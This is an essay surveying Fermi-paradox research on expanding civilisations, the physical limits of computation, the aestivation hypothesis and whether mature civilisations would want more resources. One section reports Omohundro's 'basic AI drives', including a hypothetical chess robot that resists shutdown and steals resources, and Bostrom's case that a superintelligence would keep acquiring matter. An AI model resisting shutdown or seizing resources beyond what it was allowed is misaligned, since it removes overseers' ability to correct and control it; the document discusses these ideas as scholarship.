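In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson modelled a universe in which a few civilisations expand as fast as they can. They appear at random places and spread outwards like bubbles in a liquid starting to boil. The main inputs are how often they appear, how fast they travel and how long they take to change a region visibly after arriving. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes a simpler version with only two adjustable numbers, the speed and the rate of appearance.

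Olson assumes that a singularity leads to maturity. In his model, an intelligence explosion gives each expanding civilisation the best possible technology before its ships leave, so no later civilisation can displace it. Contrary to the popular conclusion about resources, he argues that a civilisation at the limits of technology can increase its capabilities only by controlling more matter and energy. His argument does not require most civilisations to want this, because those that stay at home use so little that the few that expand end up with almost all the resources.

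Fast expanders would be hard to see coming. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and, for simplicity, that space is not expanding. At 90% of light speed, its ships would arrive about 110 million years after the light from their departure, and at 99%, only 10 million years after it. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) therefore allows for the possibility that aggressive expanders exist but we cannot yet see them, as well as the possibility that there are none.

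Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, developed a similar model. They define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. The model has three parameters:

1. **How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time.** If evolution has to pass *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. On a planet where they all happen in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap left at the end. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear on Earth, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. In a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, gaps of these lengths suggest about 12 steps and 4 steps. Allowing for differences between planets and larger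 regions, the study uses 6 for *n*, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
2. **How often grabby civilisations appear.** The study estimates this from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, by treating it as a typical time for one to begin. We do not have to become grabby ourselves for the estimate to work.
3. **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would occupy huge, visible regions of our sky. Since we see none, the study concludes that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

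The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so if their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should arise long after ours. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline, because nobody like us could appear once they had filled the universe. The puzzle largely disappears if long-lived stars are unsuitable for life and *n* is small.

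Under these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. They start in about one galaxy in a million, and each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We are unlikely to find quieter neighbours. We could expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy only if there were more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. For us to expect one to be active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one, even if each quiet civilisation lasted a million years.

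The speed estimate assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* objects that machines could spread without using energy on a galactic scale. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone in the civilisation's path. In Hanson's earlier model, a wave of expansion can also leave quiet regions behind it. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we cannot infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky.

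Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, criticises the assumptions in both Olson's model and the grabby one, and notes that Mills and colleagues have strongly challenged the idea of hard steps. His own model drops those steps. It has a constant rate at which galaxies start a self-spreading "infection", a speed and an earliest starting date. The share of galaxies taken over by now is

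*f* = 1 − e⁻ˣ

where *X* is the average number of infections that would have started in or reached a galaxy by now, and is proportional to the rate. If infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, about one per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe. Near light speed, one per billion is enough.

In this formula, ten times the half-full rate gives a universe that is 99.9% full, while a tenth of it gives one that is only 7% full. A half-full universe therefore looks like a coincidence. The grabby model offers an explanation. Whatever the rate, most civilisations in the model begin while the universe is filling up, because few have had time to arise earlier and there is no room later. This explains our situation only if we arose at a typical date, and our own date is the only one we know.

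Kipping's figures allow few exceptions to the rule that mature civilisations stay at home. If even one star in about 10¹⁶ had produced an infection spreading at a tenth of light speed, infections would fill more than 99.9% of the universe. The calculation covers only expansion that stops observers like us from arising, so police probes that left inhabited planets alone could already be everywhere.

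## From 2000: what stays scarce at the limits of physics

Galaxies stay scarce however easy they become to reach. But a civilisation would have little use for more galaxies if it could turn what it already had into anything it wanted. Wright and colleagues come close to saying it could. In the 2014 paper that named the monocultural fallacy, they argue that a spacefaring species can overcome every practical shortage except that of energy.

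### Turning every shortage into a shortage of energy

The argument starts from Wright and colleagues' "physicist's definition" of life, under which anything that uses energy and materials to copy itself is alive. Such life counts as intelligent if it can use energy to overcome local shortages. A barnacle on a whale has to wait for food to reach it, while the whale can use energy to hunt for more. People go further and make fresh water from seawater. The definition is broad enough to include an ant colony, and is meant to describe the kind of civilisation that a search for waste heat could find.

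A species that had overcome every other shortage would be *free-energy-limited*, meaning it would use all the free energy within its reach. Free energy is the part of an energy supply that can do work. Life on Earth is far from this limit. It captures only about 5% of the available sunlight for its metabolism, because most places lack enough water, phosphorus or nitrogen. Irrigation and fertiliser raise that share by supplying the missing materials.

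Water fits the argument. Modern desalination plants use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, and humanity takes roughly 4 trillion cubic metres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Replacing all of it with desalinated water would require about 5 × 10¹⁹ joules a year, or 8% of the energy humanity now uses. Nitrogen for fertiliser fits too, since the air is full of it and factories mainly need energy to turn it into a form crops can use.

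Phosphorus is harder, because it is an element and no chemical process can make more of it. A civilisation with plenty of energy could still collect it from very poor sources. The least energy needed to extract a substance from a mixture is

*E* = *RT* ln(1/*x*)

for each mole, a fixed number of atoms. Here *R* is the gas constant, 8.3 joules per mole per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *x* is the fraction of the mixture that the substance makes up. For phosphorus at one part in a billion and 300 kelvin, this is 1.7 million joules per kilogram, the energy in about 40 grams of oil. Real methods would need vastly more, because they have to process a billion parts of rock or water for each part of phosphorus. But the minimum rises slowly as the source gets poorer, so no sharp limit separates usable ores from useless ones.

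Extraction can supply only atoms that already exist. In principle, energy can be turned into matter, but the Sun's entire output would make only about 4 million tonnes a second. At that rate, making Earth's mass would take 43 million years, and by any process physicists know, half of the product would be antimatter. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, says that collecting the particles a star blows into space would work at least as well. In practice, therefore, matter remains a separate limit from energy. Wright and colleagues accept that a shortage of land, or of some element its technology depends on, could stop a single civilisation from growing.

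With enough energy and materials, a civilisation could build more living space in space habitats, but it could not make more room in one particular place where everybody wanted to live. Time is even harder to replace with energy. More power makes a ship faster, but no message can reach a star ten light years away in less than ten years.

Balbi and Lingam's calculation showed that a civilisation on a planet can reach the limit on how much waste heat it can shed before it runs out of energy. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* suggests that this limit could push a civilisation to spread out, because a larger territory can shed more heat.

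### How much a kilogram can compute

Physicists who study the far future often measure what a civilisation could achieve by how much it could compute. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that processing and storing information helps with almost any goal, whether knowledge or the largest possible number of happy minds. This measure suits a civilisation that lives as software but works poorly for people who mainly want physical things, such as gardens.

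The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), worked out the most that a computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. The greatest possible number of operations per second is

2*E* / (*πħ*)

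where *E* is the computer's energy and *ħ*, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all the computer's mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would make each one slower and leave the total unchanged. The number of distinguishable arrangements of the energy limits the memory, to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

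Such a computer would be a ball of radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with nearly every atom storing one bit, would hold about 10²⁵ bits and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Getting rid of heat is a tighter limit than speed. Lloyd supposes that the fastest computer, which weighs a kilogram, makes an error in one of every ten billion operations. Correcting the errors and expelling the resulting heat would then require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of the Sun. He concludes that real computers would have to run far below the maximum speed.

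### The cost of erasing a bit

Correcting an error produces heat because it erases information. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics do not let two different situations become exactly the same in every detail, so the difference has to survive somewhere outside the bit. It usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the least energy this requires is

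*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, it takes a hundredth of that.

The Sun's output could therefore power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 kelvin. Wright gets roughly the same number for a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, and 10⁴⁹ for a swarm as cold as its surroundings would allow. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) later raised such estimates by a third, because radiated heat carries more entropy than the simple calculation assumes.

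A colder computer can do more with each joule, but it needs larger radiators. Halving the temperature doubles the amount of computing but requires 16 times the area, because the heat a surface gives off is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Wright's example is a swarm with the mass of Jupiter at 390 kelvin. A swarm of the same thickness at 39 kelvin could compute ten times as much, but would need the mass of 10,000 Jupiters, or nearly ten Suns. Thinner sheets would need less material, although the swarm would still need some to carry heat to its radiators.

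Some writers have proposed a *Matrioshka brain*, a set of nested shells in which each shell computes with the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that nesting has no advantage for computing at Landauer's limit, because a single outer shell could do just as much. Nested shells could help with other work, such as supporting living things. Five shells, with the outermost at 10 kelvin, could reuse starlight to do about three and a half times as much work as the star's output would suggest.

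More efficient computers would only postpone a shortage. Cutting their energy use from a million times Landauer's minimum to the minimum itself would allow about 1,400 years of 1% annual growth in computing on the same power supply. After that, a civilisation would need more power, colder machines or a way to erase less information.

### What reversible computing saves

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can avoid losing it. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state. In principle, it can recover nearly all the energy it used.

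If a reversible computer had to erase only its errors and made one error in a trillion operations, 10⁴⁷ erasures a second would allow 10⁵⁹ operations a second. It would still need memory for intermediate results and blank memory for every answer it kept. The civilisation would use much less energy for each operation, but it might run short of matter to store information in.

Speed also has a cost. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that driving a computation forwards creates something like friction, and that the entropy this produces in each operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Slower operations cause less friction but leave more time for errors. If errors occur at a steady rate, the total cost of an operation lasting *t* seconds is

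*a*/*t* + *bt*

where *a* measures friction and *b* measures errors. The cost is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), and it is then 2√(*ab*). Better machines could make *a* and *b* very small, but the cost would reach zero only if one of them did.

### Making a finite supply last for ever

In 1979, Dyson proposed that a civilisation could live for ever on a fixed store of energy by using it more and more slowly. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (a 1999 preprint) that this would fail.

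Dyson assumed that a mind could run at any temperature and that its speed would be proportional to the temperature. A mind at half the temperature would think half as fast but use only a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. But a cold body loses heat very slowly, and below a certain temperature the mind would produce heat faster than it could radiate it, even at this reduced power. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate, sleeping for an ever larger share of the time while its radiators continued to cool it.

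Suppose that the share of time spent awake falls in proportion to the temperature, *T*. The average number of thoughts per second is then proportional to *T*², and the average power to *T*³. If the temperature falls with time, *t*, as *t*⁻⁰·⁴, the two rates become

thoughts ∝ *t*⁻⁰·⁸

power ∝ *t*⁻¹·²

Over all future time, the civilisation would have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy. *Universe creation on a computer* gives a more general version, taken from John Barrow and Frank Tipler, in which a finite amount of energy might be enough to process unlimited information if the temperature falls towards absolute zero.

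The scheme works only if the temperature keeps falling, and it would not keep falling if the universe's expansion continued to accelerate. Space would then contain faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. No radiator could cool below that without a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Erasing a bit would therefore always take at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), by the philosopher Clément Vidal, cites Dyson himself as saying that his scenario does not work if the acceleration continues.

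Krauss and Starkman argue that life would also be finite in other expanding universes. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, and any clock uses energy and eventually breaks. A reversible computer could delay the end, but a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite. It would eventually have to erase something or rearrange the same data forever. They say exotic effects of gravity might offer a way out, perhaps by creating new universes, but regard this as much more speculative.

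These limits are very distant for a civilisation that stays the same size. Krauss and Starkman estimate that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle survive for more than 10⁵⁰ years. A growing civilisation would reach the limits much sooner. According to *Computational capacity of the universe*, all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. If a computer that now performs 10¹⁸ operations a second doubled its speed every two years, it would have to perform 10¹²⁰ operations a second after about 680 years. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that the acceleration of the universe puts a time limit on Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power about every two years.

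### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Under Landauer's formula, a civilisation could also get more from a fixed store of energy by saving it until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after some animals' habit of sleeping through a hot summer. They propose that old civilisations may already have claimed large parts of the universe and be waiting, mostly inactive, for it to cool. This would explain why we see no sign of them.

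The radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 2.7 kelvin. This temperature falls as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach the constant minimum that Krauss and Starkman described. Each joule could then power about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it can today. By this reckoning, the energy in Earth's mass would eventually support more computation than the energy of the whole observable universe could now.

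Sandberg and colleagues list six assumptions. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, and they must be able to expand over large regions. They must coordinate well enough to keep their own members from using the resources early, and they must be able to hold their territory against others. At least some must choose to wait, and their waiting must be hard to see.

A civilisation that waits loses the light its stars emit in the meantime. The loss would be small if the civilisation could later convert the stars' remaining mass into energy, because a typical star turns less than a tenth of a per cent of its mass into light during its life. Such a civilisation would have no need to surround its stars with collectors that we might detect. Nobody knows how to convert matter so completely, and without that ability the lost starlight would matter much more.

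Hart's objection also applies to the hypothesis, since one impatient civilisation could use its resources now and be visible. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a waiting civilisation would leave machines to stop intruders, newcomers and its own members from wasting what it had saved. We might live inside a region guarded this way. The machines would have to keep working for a hundred times the present age of the universe, or build replacements that follow the same orders.

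The gain would probably be much smaller than 10³⁰, because a civilisation's own activity keeps it warm. Even a civilisation 160 million light years in radius that used only one watt would have a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten billion billion times the minimum. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. Below that, cooling no longer prevents errors, because bits change through quantum effects instead of heat. Space will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and a civilisation that waited until then could still perform roughly 300 million times as many erasures per joule as now.

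### Whether waiting is worthwhile

Bennett, who discovered how to avoid losing information, and Hanson, who modelled the race for unclaimed stars, think Sandberg and colleagues have mistaken what a computer uses up. In a reply with the physicist Jess Riedel, they argue that erasing a bit takes one bit of negentropy, the order that every working system uses up. Landauer's formula converts this into joules for a computer that sends its heat to surroundings at a fixed temperature, but a civilisation can put the entropy somewhere else.

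Suppose that it has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and that each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. It runs an engine on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one, and uses the work to erase memory. All the waste heat goes into the cold block. When both blocks have reached 250 kelvin, their total entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 446 joules per kelvin

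Erasing a bit adds *k* ln 2 to the entropy, so this is enough to erase about 5 × 10²⁵ bits. That number does not depend on the temperature of space, so the civilisation would erase no more bits by waiting a trillion years to begin. It also keeps all the heat in the two blocks. Once space is colder, it can run another engine between the blocks and space, and get the benefit described in the aestivation hypothesis.

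The universe is full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting helps only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. Even then, it could enclose some of the radiation in space and use that as a new cold block, for as long as it had matter to build containers.

This is a strong objection to sleeping if the civilisation can handle heat with almost no waste. A civilisation that let heat escape into space, as a Dyson swarm does, would lose some of the later benefit. Bennett and colleagues recognise this exception and say that their model also leaves out features of the real universe, such as the falling density of the background radiation, that might change the conclusions on both sides.

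The dispute is about when a civilisation should use its resources, and both papers give reasons to acquire them early. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to claim territory before it goes dormant. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe makes even inert matter worth controlling. A civilisation at the limits of technology that wanted to compute as much as possible could therefore value matter that we would consider useless.

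### Enough for whom

A mature civilisation could certainly end shortages of basic necessities. At 10,000 watts per person, about what an American uses, the Sun's output would be enough for 4 × 10²² people, or five trillion times the present population. Those people would still need food and homes, so matter and room would run short before energy did. A population of a few hundred billion could have plenty of both.

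Under known physics, no civilisation could be free of every binding limit. Even one that wasted nothing could reach only part of the universe, so it would have a finite amount of matter, and it would have to get rid of entropy whenever it corrected an error.

Whether a civilisation could satisfy every want depends on what its members wanted and how fast they lived. In a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, a message would need 17 minutes to cross from one side to the other. People like us would find this a minor nuisance, but to minds running a million times as fast, the wait would feel like 32 years, and more energy would not shorten it. They could slow themselves down to make the wait feel shorter, but they would then have fewer thoughts before their star burned out.

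## From 2003: whether a mature civilisation would want more resources

Since 2003, philosophers and astronomers have given reasons to think a mature civilisation would always want more resources, and reasons to think it would be content with a small part of what it could reach.

### Every unused star as a loss

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated the loss from delaying the settlement of space, assuming that happy lives are good and more of them are better. His estimate covered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose roughly a hundred trillion potential lives. If minds ran as software, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

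A civilisation that accepted this reasoning would value each additional star as much as its first, but it would not have to hurry, because stars last for billions of years. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A civilisation that wanted the whole supercluster might therefore spend a very long time at home making itself safe, and astronomers could easily conclude that it did not want more resources.

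The calculation depends on counting possible future lives. Someone who wants existing people to be happy but sees no loss if extra people never exist would have little reason to fill a supercluster. Bostrom was also writing about what people with certain values should want, and other civilisations may not share those values.

### Resources as a means to other ends

A civilisation might want more resources even if it did not value them for their own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. One is to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off and steals resources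 so that it can play more chess. In another paper, Omohundro (2007) expected this drive to promote "rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a superintelligence with no rivals could want more than the computers needed to run itself and perhaps a virtual world, even without the desire for status that often leads people to accumulate wealth. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant stars to power computers that worked out how best to run the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Once it had launched one successful self-copying probe, further expansion would require almost nothing from it, so even small benefits would be worth having. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32, provided it had no better use for those resources.

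Bostrom also argued that impatience would not end expansion. A mind that cares less about the future will see little value today in a star it could gain a million years from now, but it will care just as little about the resources it would then spend on the probe. This holds for a delay before launch, but the wait between launch and arrival still lowers the value of the star relative to the probe. If a civilisation halves the value of a benefit for every century it has to wait, a star that takes 1,000 years to reach must be worth about 1,000 times the resources spent on the probe. A probe that needs few resources could easily meet that condition, but no probe could do so for a galaxy millions of light years away.

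Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a machine whose goal is defined within a limited set of actions has no reason to look beyond them. An ordinary chess program that considers only chess moves will never consider stealing a computer. The objection is weaker for Omohundro's robot, which plans its actions in the physical world, and for a civilisation that builds starships, which would have to do the same.

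But a civilisation with scruples about using up untouched stars would lose something with every star it took, however cheaply it could reach them.

### What a second star is worth

A simple example helps to show how much depends on the shape of a civilisation's wants. Let *R* be its resources, measured in stars whose whole output it can use, and *V* the value it gets from them. Consider three possibilities:

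- Linear: *V* = *R*
- Logarithmic: *V* = log₂(1 + 100*R*)
- Levelling off: *V* = *R* / (*R* + 0.01)

With linear value, each additional star adds the same amount. With logarithmic value, each doubling of a large supply adds about the same amount. In the third case, value can never exceed 1, and it reaches half of that when the civilisation has 1% of one star's output.

All three civilisations would take a second star even if reaching it used some of their resources. Suppose the journey uses a millionth of the first star's output. For the linear civilisation, the gain is a million times the loss. For the one whose value levels off, it is still about 500,000 times the loss, because a civilisation that gains little from a second star also loses little by giving up a tiny part of its first.

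The difference between them is clearer if trying to get another star might ruin the civilisation completely, perhaps by starting a war. The table shows the greatest risk of ruin each would accept for a second star, and how many stars each would have before it stopped if every new one carried a one-in-a-million risk.

| Value | With one star | With two stars | Greatest risk it would accept for the second | Stars held when it stops |
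|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 million |
| Logarithmic | 6.66 | 7.65 | 13% | 64,000 |
| Levelling off | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 100 |

A civilisation that is nearly satisfied should therefore be cautious, but it still has a reason to expand when that is safe. A second star would be worth nothing to it only if it wanted no more resources beyond some amount.

A second star could also make the civilisation safer. If each star had an independent 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed everything around it, the third civilisation would gain about three times as much from a second star as the table implies.

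### Goods that stay scarce

Bostrom returned to plenty in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a "solved world" in which people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that this world is both post-scarcity and "post-instrumental", meaning that machines could do almost anything better than people. Even exercise would be unnecessary if tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept. Bostrom mainly asks what would then give human lives purpose.

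The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks such a world would have more unsolved problems than it seems to. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points to two things that technology cannot give everyone: control over other people and *positional goods*, whose value depends on having more or doing better than others. If a thousand people want to be among the ten richest, 990 will be disappointed, even if everyone becomes a billion times richer. Bostrom discusses both, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underestimates them.

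Competition for rank does not have to use up stars, because people could compete for ever at something like writing poetry, which needs little energy. But no supply of resources would be enough if rank depended on owning more than one's neighbours.

Security against a rival has a similar problem. Suppose that two sides have armaments *A* and *B*, and that the first side's chance of winning a war is

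*A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the two sides are equally armed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A side that doubles its armaments raises its chance to 67%, but if the other does the same, both are back at 50% and have spent twice as much. So each has a reason to keep building as long as it distrusts the other. They could agree to stop if each could check what the other was doing, but that would be hard between stars because any observation is years out of date.

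### How little a prosperous population needs

The case for expecting a civilisation to stop seeking more resources once it has enough is strongest when its members are like us. In *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) estimated how much energy a large and prosperous human population would need. They relied on earlier research which found that well-being may peak at an energy use of about 75 billion joules per person per year. Ten billion people would then need 7.5 × 10²⁰ joules a year, which solar panels on 3% of Earth's land could supply. Thirty billion people would need panels on 8.9% of the land, an area about the size of China and India combined.

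Even thirty billion people would use less than a two-thousandth of the energy of a Type I civilisation, and less than a hundredth of the amount at which waste heat would significantly warm the climate. Kopparapu and colleagues conclude that civilisations may never need Dyson swarms and that none may have spread across a galaxy. The latest infrared search by Wright and colleagues would miss a civilisation like this, because it could detect only energy capture about 10²⁰ times that of humanity's solar panels in space.

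The average person already uses about 75 billion joules a year, and Americans use about four times as much, so people do not stop at the amount that seems to do them the most good. The conclusion holds anyway, because thirty billion people living like Americans would use only about a five-hundredth of the energy of a Type I civilisation.

A bigger uncertainty is whether people would still want similar things centuries from now. If energy use per person grew by 1% a year, thirty billion people who started at the American level would reach Type I in about 630 years. Readers of Centauri Dreams suggested it might grow because the very rich keep consuming more and others envy them, because poorer ores take more energy to mine, and because AI needs power even if the population is stable. If people became software, the population could also grow as fast as someone built computers to run the copies.

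### Turning inward

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), expect advanced civilisations to consist of machines, for which territorial instincts inherited from biological evolution would no longer matter. They follow the historian Steven Dick, who proposed that cultures improve their intelligence whenever they can. Such civilisations would want to compute as efficiently as possible, and Landauer's limit means they could do more computation with each joule somewhere cold. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore predict that these civilisations will move to the outer Galaxy, where less starlight would warm them. They would travel slowly as stored information and stay compact, because the parts of a widely scattered mind would have to wait years for messages from one another.

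Given Ćirković and Bradbury's figures for local radiation, a large black object floating between the stars near the Sun would settle at about 3.5 kelvin if it used no power. Outside the Galaxy it could cool to no less than 2.7 kelvin, which would cut the minimum energy needed to erase a bit by only about 22%. A civilisation could get most of the advantage of a lower temperature just by moving away from its own star.

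They compare these civilisations to city-states, which they say have been much more common in history than empires. But city-states also founded colonies. The Phoenician cities that founded Carthage were Newman and Sagan's first example of how settlement spreads.

Ćirković and Bradbury say their most controversial assumption is that all advanced civilisations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They defend it by arguing that both pleasure-seekers and high achievers would want the greatest possible computing capacity and efficiency. This defence partly undermines their conclusion, because even an efficient civilisation could increase its capacity further by collecting more matter and energy. Communication delays would not prevent this if its work could be divided into parts that rarely needed to communicate.

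The futurist John Smart thinks the move inwards goes much further. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that a universal process of development, similar to the growth of an embryo, leads every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". Its technology becomes ever smaller, denser and more efficient until it ends up in something like a black hole. According to Universe Today, Smart thinks black holes would be attractive as sources of energy, lenses for observing the universe and a way to travel forward in time.

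Computer chips have become smaller and more efficient, as the hypothesis would predict, but people have responded by making more of them and using more electricity. Miniaturisation on Earth has therefore not reduced the demand for resources. The hypothesis is also hard to test, as *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) suggests, because the most advanced civilisations would become impossible to detect. Smart predicts that astronomers should see the signals from inhabited planets stop as each civilisation turns inward, but testing this requires detecting such signals first.

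In his Scientific American essay, the astronomer Avi Loeb gives a simpler reason for staying at home. Space is dangerous, and a civilisation with an artificial habitat that met all its needs might find the world outside boring. He compares its members to babies in the womb, who have everything they need and so do not cry. Loeb also thinks isolation would protect them from "space pirates" seeking to steal their technology. But a civilisation that feared pirates might want the outer defences that Bostrom described, and one that planned to outlive its star would eventually need another source of energy.

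### Cooperation and diminishing returns

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, combines two reasons why old civilisations might leave most of a galaxy alone. The first is that extra resources bring them little benefit. Economists often say that returns diminish if each extra unit adds less than the one before. Vallstrom's definition is stricter. The benefit *f*(*x*) of having *x* resources must eventually stay below some constant multiple of

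*x*^(1/*n*)

for every whole number *n*, however large. The logarithm passes this test, but the square root fails it at *n* = 3. Vallstrom cites research in which people's satisfaction with life rose roughly with the logarithm of their income.

Even with logarithmic returns, a galaxy would still be valuable. Going from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, and going from one star to a hundred billion takes another 37. If every doubling is equally valuable, settling the Galaxy would be worth more than four-fifths as much as going from our present power supply to a Dyson swarm. Vallstrom's conclusion would be more secure if value levelled off completely.

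His second reason is that evolution often favours cooperation, especially among those who have plenty. A hunter who catches more than she can eat loses little by sharing, and the person she feeds may save her life when her own luck is bad. Vallstrom expects that wealth will make societies more cooperative, and that AI systems will face the same pressure to cooperate. But in experiments he cites, people who could divide a sum of money however they liked gave away a smaller share when the sum was larger.

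A cooperative civilisation would have a good reason not to take stars that others were using. Its reason for leaving empty stars alone is less clear, since this would help nobody unless others wanted them later or valued them as wilderness.

### Whether one exception is enough

Hart's objection, that a few exceptions could settle the Galaxy, also has an evolutionary version. Schwitzgebel points out that evolution needs only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce, which a self-copying AI could have. If its copies multiplied faster than they died, they would eventually compete for resources with everyone else, including those who had no wish to reproduce. He expects a future without such competition to be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage could restart it. The competition might still be friendly, since evolution can favour cooperation, loyalty or even good artistic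 taste.

Vallstrom replies that colonies cannot keep multiplying exponentially, for much the same geometrical reason as in von Hoerner's growth limit. This constraint slows an expanding lineage but does not stop it from taking territory that others leave empty.

Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes a different reply from Smart. He says that civilisations that resist the move inwards would be "developmental failures", and that such failures are very rare late in the development of living things. But an embryo that develops wrongly usually dies without descendants, while a civilisation that failed to turn inwards could go on founding colonies. If only one settled system in a million kept expanding, and its colonies doubled in number every 100,000 years, they would outnumber all the others after about two million years.

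Selection works only while there is room to expand and variation to select from. Bostrom notes that a late starter may find everything within reach already taken, so the first civilisation to spread might keep its territory even if a later one could reproduce faster. Selection would also have little effect if self-copying probes changed as little as Wiley expects.

A well-coordinated civilisation could also stop its members from leaving, even if they wanted more stars. Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its stability might refuse to develop technologies that would help rebels. Self-copying starships could be one such technology, because a small group that escaped with one could build an independent power within a few centuries.

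None of this would restrain a civilisation that arose elsewhere. To keep newcomers out, a contented civilisation would have to guard stars it did not want, and Ćirković and Bradbury doubt that policing the Galaxy could ever be worthwhile. If they are right, their city-states would leave most of the Galaxy open to anyone who wanted it.

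## From 2009: the argument that growth stops before the galaxy is settled

Explanations based on contentment fail if even one civilisation keeps wanting to grow. A limit on growth might explain more, because it could stop that civilisation too. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggested that no civilisation can sustain exponential or similarly fast growth long enough to fill a galaxy and stay there. Those that tried would have slowed down or collapsed.

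### What the silence rules out

The usual argument concludes that there are no other civilisations in the Galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum rewrote it so that it applies only to fast-growing ones:

1. If a fast-growing civilisation existed, it would be here.
2. If it were here, we would have observed it.
3. We have not observed it.
4. Therefore, no fast-growing civilisation exists.

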